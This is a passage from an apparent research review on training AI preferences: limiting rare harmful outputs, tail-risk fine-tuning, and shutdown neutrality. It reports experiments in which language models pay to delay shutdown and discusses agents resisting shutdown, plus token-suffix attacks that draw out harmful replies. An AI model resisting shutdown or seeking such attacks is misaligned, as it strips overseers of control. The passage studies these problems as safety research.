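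If neither defense works, the whole-ranking view no longer has a stable ranking to constrain. This does little to support the choice-only view, because an agent without a stable ranking still chooses from every menu, and its choice from one menu is then even less reliable evidence of what it will choose from the next.

### Menus that never arise

Another objection is that the theorem concerns all menus, but a deployed agent will meet very few of the 1,048,575 nonempty menus that twenty options can form. If at most k options are ever missing at once, a consistent agent always takes one of its top k + 1. A developer who is confident that no more than two of the twenty will be missing at once therefore has to get only the top three places right, and can ignore the order of the other seventeen.

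This is a good answer for a robot with a short list of actions and known ways of failing. It is much less reassuring when an attacker chooses the menu, because the attacker will look for menus that developers thought too unlikely to check. It also assumes a fixed list of options, but in the happiness example the trouble came from new options that entered at the top of the ranking. In a chatbot, blocking one harmful sentence leaves countless rewordings of it, so k is small only if the developer can block whole kinds of reply at once.

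### Acceptable options above unacceptable ones

Much of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish choosing the *best* option from choosing an *acceptable* one. To choose the best available option on every menu, a consistent agent needs the whole ranking in the right order. To choose an acceptable option whenever there is one, it only needs to rank every acceptable option above every unacceptable one. This condition is necessary because if a harmful reply outranks a vague but harmless one, the agent gives the harmful reply when those are the only two options. It is also sufficient because the highest-ranked option on a mixed menu is then always acceptable. The order within each group can be anything, but this doesn't mean training the agent to be indifferent between the options in a group.

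This weaker demand takes far less information to specify than the full order. For ten options, it takes ten yes-or-no judgments, or at most 10 bits, compared with 21.8 bits for the full order and 3.3 bits for naming the best option.

If the agent can always do nothing, and doing nothing is acceptable, an even weaker constraint is enough. Doing nothing has to rank above every unacceptable option, but the order of the options below it doesn't matter because the agent will never choose them. An agent that ranks doing nothing first meets this standard but is useless, so developers would still need to train it to act. Doing nothing can also be unacceptable, as when a driving system stops responding at highway speed.

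Herbert Simon described a similar chooser, the "satisficing" agent, in 1955. In Rubinstein and Salant's version, the agent sorts options into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and takes the first satisfactory one on the list. If there is none, it takes the last option, however bad. Constraining only an agent's choice leaves the same gap. When every remaining option is harmful, the constraint gives no guidance, so the agent's ranking of the harmful options matters.

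Rajput and colleagues' experiments suggest that yes-or-no judgments may also be steadier than rankings. When they asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option, increasing the number of options to as many as 128 changed the ratios between its answers by only about 2%. However, the option with the strongest "yes" was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from the full list. This makes the method poorly suited to finding the single best label, but it may suit a system that has to keep harmful options below a threshold. The questions were about correct labels, though, and judgments of harm could behave differently.

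The weaker demand also needs less agreement among people. Suppose three people rank a refusal, a vague reply and a partial answer. The first prefers them in that order, the second puts the vague reply first, then the partial answer, then the refusal, and the third puts the partial answer first, then the refusal, then the vague reply. Two of the three prefer the refusal to the vague reply, two prefer the vague reply to the partial answer, and two prefer the partial answer to the refusal, so the majority's preferences give a developer no ranking to copy. The problem extends beyond majority voting. *On the Arrow property* (2001) summarizes Arrow's impossibility theorem as showing that, under certain natural conditions, with three or more options, any method of combining people's preferences except dictatorship leads to choices that fit no ranking. But all three people may still put a reply with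 bomb-making instructions last, which is the only agreement the weaker demand requires. They could still disagree about borderline replies, and the developer would have to decide which of those to rule out.

### Good order, too much probability

Neither the full ranking nor the weaker demand limits how often an agent that samples does harm, and the problem is worst when there are many bad options. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.02 and gives each of 980 different harmful replies with probability 0.001. The refusal is 20 times as likely as any of them, so every acceptable option ranks above every unacceptable one. The model always refuses if it picks the most likely whole reply, but it gives a harmful reply 98% of the time if it samples at temperature 1. Reducing that to 1% while keeping the harmful replies equally likely would require making the refusal about 97,000 times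 as likely as each of them, which wouldn't change the ranking.

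## The case for limiting the probability of harmful options

A model can rank every acceptable option above every unacceptable one and still do harm in 98% of its samples, as the example with 980 harmful replies showed. When an agent samples, the harm it does depends on the total probability of the harmful options and the number of samples, not on how the options are ranked. Supporters of this view conclude that training should limit that probability directly, and that heavily used models need a stricter limit. Since users query models billions of times a day, as Angell and colleagues point out, the limit may have to be far below one in a million.

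### The fading training signal

Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to reaching such a low probability. Zhao and colleagues explain that it directly lowers a bad response's probability only when the model samples that response. Otherwise the probability falls only indirectly, because other responses become more likely or because training against a similar response carries over. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad responses to learn from. If one in a million responses is harmful and each training step uses 250 samples, only about one step in 4,000 includes a harmful response.

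The signal would fade even if the algorithm could average over every possible response. Consider a model that applies a softmax to one score per response. Let π(a) be the probability of response a, and let A(a) be its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the model's responses. When the model draws a response, raising the score of a changes the log-probability of the drawn response at a rate of 1 − π(a) if that response is a, and −π(a) if it is any other. Multiplying by the drawn response's advantage and averaging over all draws gives

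average push on the score of a = π(a) × A(a),

because the advantages average to zero. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) includes a short proof of this result.

Suppose acceptable replies get a reward of 1 and harmful ones get 0. When harmful replies have a probability of 0.1, the gradient on their score is −0.09. At a probability of 0.001, it is about −0.001. With a constant step size, cutting the probability from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about ten times as much training as cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01, and cutting it from 0.001 to 0.0001 takes about 100 times as much.

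In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that if two reward functions differ only on responses that are unlikely enough at the start of training, training on either one produces nearly the same model. They call a reward error on such a response "benign" because it barely affects the outcome. This is a problem for preventing rare harm, because correctly giving a rare harmful response a low reward also barely affects the outcome. The theorem covers a simplified model with a single prompt, and the longer the training, the less likely the responses must be at the start. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) gives a related proof that the entire average update shrinks toward zero as the probability of any one type of outcome approaches 1.

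A rare bad response can still have a large effect in the training step where it appears. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) treats this as a defect because one such response can distort the direction of the update. Osband's method shrinks updates from responses that are both unlikely and worse than average. A response with a probability of 0.001 and an advantage of −1 keeps only about a thousandth of its usual weight. Osband reports better results than standard methods on tasks such as image recognition and continuous control. But the method further weakens the already small direct signal against rare harms, so it could improve a model's average performance while leaving its rare failures worse.

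Even perfect training would leave some chance of harm, because a penalty keeps the new model close to the reference model. Under the usual form of this penalty, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/k), where r is the reward and k is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time and otherwise refuses, and k is 2. If the refusal scores 10 points higher, perfect training cuts the probability of the harmful reply to about 1 in 15,000. If the refusal scores only 2 points higher, the probability is still 0.37%. The two reward functions rank the replies in the same order, but harm is about 54 times as likely under the second.

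### Measuring the worst outcomes

Limiting average harm does not reliably prevent severe harm in a few cases, because many harmless responses can offset a few terrible ones. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) gives a short proof. For example, if harm must average at most 0.1, it can still reach 1.9 in 5% of cases as long as it is zero in the rest. The paper's method fine-tunes a model on a new task while capping the fraction of safety examples on which the desired response becomes much less likely. It outperformed existing defenses on three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, even though half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. But the cap applies to the fraction of prompts affected, so it doesn't directly limit the probability of a rare harmful reply to any one prompt.

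A common measure of the tail is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, where α is called the risk level. Suppose 99% of Model A's replies are worth 10 points and 1% are worth −90, while Model B's replies are always worth 9.

| Outcomes counted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All (the ordinary average) | 9 | 9 |
| Worst 50% | 8 | 9 |
| Worst 5% | −10 | 9 |
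| Worst 1% | −90 | 9 |

At a risk level of 5%, one-fifth of the outcomes counted for Model A are worth −90 and the rest are worth 10, so their average is −10. Training on CVaR at any level below 100% gives a reason to prefer Model B, while training on the ordinary average does not.

Unlike the tail probability, CVaR reflects how bad the outcomes are. But if the risk level is too high, rare harm can barely change it. If Model A gave its terrible reply with a probability of one in a million, its CVaR at a risk level of 10% would be 9.999, almost the same as if it never gave that reply.

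*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes a way to avoid relying on a single risk level. The method pushes the new model to be no more likely than the reference model to produce responses with harm scores above any given threshold. This guards against making severe harm more likely, but matching the reference model isn't enough if that model already does harm too often.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning

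Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied CVaR to preference training. Their method generates batches of responses and scores them. It first updates the model on whole batches, so that the model also learns from successes, and then gradually narrows the updates to the lowest-scoring responses.

In one experiment, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was trained to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, its continuations had an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary preference training, though the scores varied widely across three training runs. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, improved from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run.

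These results are mainly about difficult prompts, not rare replies. When Chaudhary and colleagues varied the settings on the movie-review task, the final selection ranged from the worst 20% to the worst 40% of each batch. The method also finds only the bad responses that the model generates, so the training signal against the rarest ones still fades.

Another drawback is that the developer has to fix the risk level before training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train one model that takes the risk level as an input. A deployer could then choose a strict level for medical advice and a looser one for creative writing. During training, the algorithm draws a risk level at random for each prompt. A small network blends several sets of parameter adjustments according to that level, and another network estimates the score below which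 a response belongs to the tail.

They trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at the levels in between. On a safety benchmark at a level of 0.2, it scored 8.54, close to the 8.58 of a model trained for that level. A model trained for a level of 0.9 scored 5.57, and the original model scored only 0.98 when the prompt stated the desired level.

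On this benchmark, though, adjusting the level made little difference. The model trained for a level of 0.1 came within 0.06 points of the adjustable model at all four test levels. It seemed to fall further behind on movie reviews, where it scored 0.79 to the adjustable model's 0.90 at a level of 0.8, but those scores varied widely between runs. The strictest training level covered the worst tenth of responses, a far larger share than one in a million.

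### RePULSe

Zhao and colleagues designed RePULSe to keep the training signal from fading. It trains a second language model, called the proposal, to find bad responses that the main model rarely produces. Each training step has five parts:

1. The main model generates responses to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. The proposal, which can start as a copy of the main model, generates its own responses to the same prompts, and the reward model scores those too.
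3. The algorithm weights the proposal's responses so that they approximate draws from a target distribution that favors low rewards.
4. It updates the proposal to match the target more closely.
5. It updates the main model, using its own responses to raise the average reward and the weighted responses to lower the probability of bad ones.

The target gives each response s a probability proportional to p(s) × e^(−βr(s)), where p(s) is its probability under the main model, r(s) is its reward, and β controls how strongly the target is weighted toward low rewards. It therefore concentrates on responses that are both bad and relatively likely. For example, Agent 1 refuses with probability 0.95, replies vaguely with probability 0.049 and gives the harmful reply with probability 0.001. If these responses earn rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and β = 5, the harmful reply has a probability of 73% under the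 target.

The algorithm can't sample from the target exactly, because that would require adding up the weights of all possible responses. So it samples from the proposal and weights each response in proportion to its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. Zhao and colleagues want the proposal to find many kinds of bad response, so they train it with an objective that heavily penalizes missing any part of the target.

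The main model's update has two terms:

E over s from p [(r(s) − b) ∇log p(s)] − λ × E over s from the target [∇log p(s)]

Here E is an average, ∇log p(s) is the direction that makes s more likely, b is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the example, it pushes the harmful reply's score down by about 0.002 on average. With λ = 0.1, the second term pushes it down by about 0.073, or 37 times as much. The second term can also fade as the harmful reply becomes rarer, depending on β. If the harmful reply's probability falls to one in a million and the vague reply's stays at 0.049, the harmful reply makes up only 0.3% of the target when β = 5, but more than 99% when β = 20.

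In an earlier design, Zhao and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the target samples, which raises the probability of responses that score above the sample average. Since most of the samples were bad, this raised the probability of the less bad ones, and the model quickly learned to produce them. Training a model on the ranking of its bad options can therefore make some of them more common. The final version lowers the probability of every response it draws from the target.

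#### The two-token experiment

Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe in a setting small enough for exact calculation. They trained DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, with a toxicity classifier as the reward model. A completion counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so they could compute the total probability of bad completions instead of estimating it from samples.

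Standard reinforcement learning lowered that probability quickly at first, then made little progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a much lower level with nearly the same average reward. By the end, the main model typically wrote "member member" or "contributor contributor," while the proposal wrote one of those nouns followed by a vulgar word. The completions were repetitive because this test had no penalty for moving away from the original model. Adding a strong penalty made them more varied, and RePULSe still achieved a better tradeoff between return and bad completions.

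#### Experiments on chat models

They then trained two small chat models on 20,000 prompts, a mix of ordinary requests and requests designed to draw out harmful replies.

| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 135 million | about 1 billion |
| Maximum response length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Approximate reward range | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Reward that counts as bad | below −5 | below −7 |
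| New prompts in the test | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Samples per prompt | 5 | 4 |
| Training runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, with a variant that penalizes low rewards more heavily, and with a version of RePULSe without a separate proposal. Every method received the same total number of samples, so RePULSe, which splits its samples between two models, updated the main model half as often.

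On both models, RePULSe improved the tradeoff between average return (reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model) and the rate of bad responses. For SmolLM, it did so only where that rate was low. RePULSe's advantage was larger when all the methods made the same number of updates.

RePULSe also appeared to make the models harder to attack. For each of ten prompts, an algorithm searched for ten tokens that would draw out a harmful reply when added to the prompt. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 sampled replies was harmful. Attacks generally succeeded less often after RePULSe, but ten prompts are too few to measure the difference precisely.

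#### Limits of RePULSe

Each RePULSe update takes about twice as much sampling and computing time as an ordinary one, so it is worthwhile only when further ordinary training would achieve little. Zhao and colleagues used strong penalties for moving away from the reference model so that training would nearly finish with little compute. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could still beat the other methods after the same number of updates, but it did much worse than they did when they were given twice as many.

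The method might not work as well on larger models that start out safer, because a proposal that rarely produces a bad response has little to learn from. The tests also can't confirm very low rates of bad responses. Each run of the SmolLM test used 50,000 samples, so a model that responds badly one time in a million would usually show no bad responses. A proposal trained from a capable model would also be dangerous if someone stole or leaked it, since its purpose is to produce harmful text.

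RePULSe also depends on a reward model to identify harm. If the reward model gives a harmful response a high score, the proposal isn't trained to produce it. Low-scoring responses aren't always harmful, either. On harmless prompts, such as a question about using a plunger, SmolLM's proposal tended to write nonsense. The strict thresholds for bad responses excluded most nonsense, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds also missed some undesirable responses.

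### When better options disappear

An option with a low probability under one selection rule can become likely when a better option is missing. Suppose developers train Agent 2 until its harmful reply is as rare as Agent 1's, and all the probability removed from that reply goes to the refusal.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 before | Agent 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the refusal | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
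| Probability of the vague reply | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Probability of the harmful reply | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| Chance of harm at temperature 2 | 2.6% | 18% | 3% |
| Chance of harm if the refusal is unavailable | 2% | 98% | 50% |

The training makes Agent 2 safer in every row, but Agent 2 is still 25 times as likely as Agent 1 to do harm when it can't refuse. That risk depends on how likely the harmful reply is relative to the vague one. To lower the risk to 2% by suppressing only the harmful reply, developers would have to cut that reply's probability by another factor of about 50, to 0.00002.

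Defenders of tail limits reply that developers can train for the selection rule that the deployed system uses. They can sample at the temperature they will use in deployment and, if the system picks the best of several drafts, train for that step too. They can also include prompts in which the surrounding software has rejected a refusal with an error message, and limit the probability of harm there. This approach suits language models because it measures what the model does after reading the error message, without assuming that blocking one reply leaves the odds between the others unchanged.

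The reply works only for situations that developers anticipate. Protection on every menu requires something close to the ranking condition that puts acceptable options above unacceptable ones. Suppose blocking some options does leave the relative odds of the rest unchanged, and the probability of harm must be at most 1% on every menu with at least one acceptable option. The hardest menu contains all the harmful options and only the least likely acceptable one. That acceptable option must be at least 99 times as likely as all the harmful ones together, so every acceptable option has to outrank every harmful one by a wide margin. No language model could meet this condition for individual strings of text, since any acceptable reply has countless improbable wordings, but a model might meet it for broad kinds of reply.

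### Certifying the tail without retraining

Developers can also control the tail with a filter, without changing the model. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) show how to choose the filter's cutoff with a statistical guarantee. They start with an automatic harm score, such as the output of a toxicity classifier, and a set of prompts, each with several responses that people have rated for harm. For each possible cutoff, they keep the responses with automatic scores below it and record the worst remaining human rating for each prompt. They estimate the CVaR of these worst ratings, add a margin for sampling error and choose the loosest cutoff that keeps the total within a target. In use, the system generates responses until one passes.

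With enough rated prompts, the true tail risk will stay within the target at roughly the chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. The guarantee doesn't require the automatic score to agree with human ratings. A poor score leads to a stricter cutoff, so the system must generate more responses before one passes. If a quarter of the responses to every prompt pass, it must generate four on average. The guarantee holds for any way of choosing among the responses that pass, because the method counts the worst rating among them, and this partly answers the worry about selection rules.

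Chen and colleagues tested the method on responses from LLaMA 2 7B to 10,000 prompts, and it kept the tail risk within the target. But they used a toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and the tails they controlled covered the worst 10% to 50% of outcomes. Controlling much rarer harm would require far more ratings. By simple counting, ruling out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million rated responses, none of them harmful. The guarantee also covers only prompts drawn from the same population as those used for the ratings, so it may fail against an attacker who writes unusual prompts to get harmful replies past the filter.

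## The case for leaving some options unranked

Under the three positions so far, training should make an agent favor good options over bad ones. Under the fourth, an agent should leave some options unranked, because any order between them would give it a reason to interfere with something people want to control. The best-developed example is shutdown. An agent that can achieve more by running longer has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and one that prefers to stop early has a reason to provoke them into doing so. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have no preference between stopping earlier and stopping later.

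Thornley calls a course of action that runs until shutdown a trajectory, and the time it takes is its length. Under the proposal, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, so that it can do its job well, but no preference between any two of different lengths.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers A to B if it would always take A when offered the two. It lacks a preference if it would sometimes take A and sometimes B.

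An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, and slightly improving one option helps to tell them apart. Thornley's earlier essay *The shutdown problem* (2024) gives the example of two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills. Someone who is indifferent between them will always take the first once it holds a fourth bill, because any improvement settles a choice between options the agent is indifferent between. The same person may lack a preference between a career as an accountant and one as a clown, and still lack one when the clown's salary rises slightly. Thornley's term for this is a preferential gap, which means that at least one improvement or worsening leaves the agent without a preference.

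A complete ranking can contain ties but no unranked pairs, so an agent that cares about money will sometimes also care about when it is shut down. Suppose the agent prefers a long trajectory that earns $2 to a long one that earns $1. Now take any short trajectory, where shutdown comes sooner. If the agent is indifferent between the short trajectory and the $1 one, it must prefer the $2 one to the short one. If it is indifferent between the short trajectory and the $2 one, it must prefer the short one to the $1 one. Either way, it has a preference between trajectories of different lengths. The agent can avoid such preferences while still preferring more money only if it leaves some pairs of trajectories unranked.

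### Why one choice cannot reveal a gap

An agent that chooses A over B once might prefer A, be indifferent between them, or leave the two unranked. Telling these apart requires observing repeated choices between A and B, and then more choices from a changed set of options.

| | Prefers A | Indifferent | Has a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between A and B | A | A or B | A or B |
| Many choices between A and B | always A | a mixture | a mixture |
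| Many choices after a slight improvement to B | A, unless the improvement is large enough | always B | a mixture, for some improvements |

Training that scores each choice separately can't target a gap. If A scores higher than B, the best policy always takes A. If they score the same, every mixture earns the same average reward, so the reward neither produces nor preserves any particular one. Training an agent to choose randomly requires a reward that depends on several choices together, and a gap also requires the randomness to persist when the options' values change.

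### Why a neutral agent would allow shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between running for a shorter or longer time need not resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent in the real world is never certain when shutdown will come. Each length remains possible whether the agent resists or allows shutdown, so it is choosing between two sets of odds over those lengths.

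The next step in the argument is the assumption that competent agents don't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when they have no preference between them. If a prize wheel at an ice cream shop offers five flavors, a customer with no preference among them won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. Applied to shutdown, this assumption gives a condition Thornley calls Neutrality, under which the agent never gives anything up to change the odds of different trajectory lengths.

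Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. The agent must give up one paperclip to resist shutdown, but resisting makes a late shutdown much more likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that shutdown comes late | 10% | 90% |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

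An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each length, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives more paperclips at both lengths. Thornley argues that this generalizes because resistance almost always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goal. One exception is accidental resistance, such as building a factory on top of the only shutdown button. To address this, Thornley proposes installing several independent ways to shut the agent down.

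### The DReST reward

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents toward POST with a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through the same environment many times, 32 in their experiments, and can't remember earlier rounds. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

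Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose its current trajectory length. The variable k is the number of available lengths, and m is the greatest coin value the agent could collect in a trajectory of the chosen length.

In one of the simplest environments, shutdown comes after two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds a third. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button, or a coin worth 4 if it presses it. Each is the most valuable coin available for that length, so c/m, the value collected divided by the maximum available, is 1 for both. With λ = 0.9, the reward in the first round is 1. In the second round, it is 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, if the agent repeats its first length, and 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05, if it switches.

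Over 32 rounds, an agent that always picks the same length earns about 15.9, while one that picks between the two lengths at random with equal probability earns about 32.7 on average. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, about 32.9, but it requires remembering the previous round. An even random split is best for an agent without memory.

The multiplier depends on the length but not on the coin, so the agent still benefits from performing well within each length. If it presses the button and then collects a coin worth 2, it earns half of what it could have. Dividing by m makes the reward train a gap between lengths. If the long trajectory's coin were worth 40 instead of 4, collecting it would still give a c/m of 1, and an even split between lengths would still be best.

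### Experiments with DReST

Cullen and colleagues measured two properties. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length),

which with two lengths runs from 0, when the agent always picks the same one, to 1, when it splits evenly. Usefulness is the average fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects, where "available" means available within its chosen length.

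#### Reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers trained small neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to collect coins in 976 gridworlds of up to five squares by five. They tested the agents on 200 new gridworlds, comparing those trained with DReST to those trained with an ordinary reward equal to the coin's value.

| | PPO, ordinary | PPO, DReST | A2C, ordinary | A2C, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
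| Neutrality, new gridworlds | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Usefulness, training gridworlds | 0.947 | 0.886 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| Usefulness, new gridworlds | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.635 | 0.742 |

The DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary ones in new gridworlds, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. They suspect that random choice kept the agents from memorizing the training set. In shorter runs with PPO and DReST, more varied training also raised neutrality in new gridworlds, from 0.524 with only 34 training gridworlds to 0.805 with the full set.

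#### Language models

Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 400 written versions of the coin problem. On 1,000 new prompts, it chose the best long trajectory 436 times and the best short one 564 times, and never chose a worse option. They also tested it on 100 prompts in which it could give up coins to influence a human overseer and make a late shutdown more likely. It did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained with an ordinary reward.

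A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports experiments on larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 2,048 training prompts described tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each offered a better and a worse result at the default shutdown time, and another such pair after a request for more time. The first test used 500 similar prompts about new kinds of task.

The second test gave the models a problem absent from training: whether to accept lower scores to change the odds of shutdown. In one of its 500 prompts, the model is drafting a mayor's speech. It has a 60% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 4 and a 40% chance of a late shutdown with a score of 9. It can spend time to change those chances to 30% and 70%, but this lowers the scores to 3 and 8. A neutral agent would refuse because the score is lower whether shutdown comes early or late, even though the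 expected score rises from 6.0 to 6.5.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts on which paying is the likeliest option | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

How good the second result looks depends on the selection rule. If the models always took the most likely option, they would almost never pay. If they sampled at temperature 1, Qwen would pay 30% of the time and Llama 23%. Neutrality requires them never to pay.

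In a further test, the models could change the odds of shutdown in ways that also raised the score at each length. Qwen favored these changes, as a neutral agent should, but Llama tended not to make them. Llama may partly have learned to avoid changing the odds of shutdown, rather than to be neutral about it. All these tests used gridworlds or multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how an agent trained this way would behave during long, open-ended work.

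### Does random choice show a lack of preference?

Thornley's definition of a preference refers only to behavior, so an agent that chooses at random lacks a preference even if it does so only because training rewarded randomness. Cullen and colleagues defend this usage by pointing out that a person who preferred A but took B 30% of the time would seem irrational. The definition suits language models less well. Agent 1 in the earlier example refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, yet by this standard it lacks a preference between refusing and giving the harmful reply.

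It matters for safety whether an agent that chooses at random between options is also unwilling to give something up to get a particular one. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach this. A coffee-fetching robot can pick at random between two identical cups, but it would lose reward if it spent its user's money bribing the barista for a particular one. The test with the mayor's speech checks directly whether random choice and this unwillingness go together, and its results support a tendency but not a firm rule.

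### Pressure toward coherent preferences

People often argue that capable agents will eliminate gaps in their preferences because others can exploit those gaps. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but doesn't rank B against either. It might trade A+ for B, then B for A, and end up with an option it likes less than the one it started with.

*The shutdown problem* replies that an agent with gaps can follow a policy that avoids such losses, for example by refusing A once it has given up A+. But the essay concedes that such an agent then acts as if it preferred B to A. After enough varied choices, it would behave like an agent with a complete ranking. The essay also concedes that agents have a reason to protect their preferences from change but no similar reason to protect their gaps. Thornley tentatively answers that filling a gap would use resources without improving the result at any given length,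 so a neutral agent wouldn't fill it.

In Thornley's later paper, the gaps in the agent's ranking matter less once training is over. If every option the agent really faces leaves some chance of each trajectory length, it never has to choose between trajectories of definitely different lengths. Thornley proves that, under a few further conditions, the agent has a complete ranking of the options it does face. The gaps still matter because they shape that ranking during training. The experiments did not test whether neutrality survives further training or an agent's attempts to modify itself.

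### The price of ignoring length

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that measuring usefulness within each length hides a loss in performance. Thorstad compares a neutral agent to a tax evader who reasons that keeping the money is better whether or not jail follows, ignoring that paying the tax makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores the benefits of staying in operation. If a short trajectory offered one coin and a long one 1,000, an agent that chose each half the time would score perfectly on usefulness but collect on average about half the coins it could. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

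Thornley argues that neutral agents can still make long-term investments, because they act as if the chance of shutdown at each moment were fixed. But these agents can also be reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 honestly with a 1% risk of early shutdown, or steal $2 with a 99% risk. If it keeps running, it makes another $100. Honest work is worth $100 on average and theft $3, yet a neutral agent that cares only about money steals, because theft pays $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early.

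Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. *The shutdown problem* adds that some recklessness is unavoidable. An agent that gives up a dollar to disable its shutdown button faces the same payoffs as one that gives up a dollar by working honestly, so an agent that considers only money can't refuse to disable the button without also refusing to work honestly. Thorstad questions whether the tradeoff is worthwhile, since existing arguments don't establish that agents would resist a shutdown request when continuing would cause a catastrophe.

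### Beyond shutdown

Trajectory length suits this approach unusually well because developers can easily observe it, and so reward it accurately, and because they want the agent not to influence it. The approach is less suited to harmful replies. Developers want a chatbot never to choose one, but if training left a harmful reply and a refusal unranked, the chatbot would choose between them at random.

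*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a broader case for leaving gaps in an agent's ranking. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine learns a person's preferences from their signals and tries to satisfy them. One of its conditions is that preferences about the task and about shutdown should not depend on each other.

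Even a perfectly neutral agent would need other training to rank trajectories of the same length. The paperclip maker allows shutdown, but until someone switches it off, its only goal is still to make paperclips. Neutrality by itself also gives an agent no reason to repair a broken shutdown button. *The shutdown problem* treats repairing the button as a separate goal that developers would have to train.

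## How often repeated sampling produces harmful responses

Limiting the tail is worthwhile only if models still give harmful responses often enough to matter after safety training. Most safety tests can't check this because they sample only one or a few replies to each harmful request, so a model that refuses 999 times in 1,000 will usually pass.

### Ten thousand replies to the same request

Angell and colleagues sampled far more replies. They used the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful questions, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. They left out jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Five safety-trained open models answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A small language model trained to grade such replies scored each one from 0 to 1, and replies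 scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 5 of the 313 requests. After 10,000 samples, it had given a harmful reply to almost three-quarters of them at least once. This is strong evidence that the greedy reply alone is not enough to judge the safety of a model that samples its replies.

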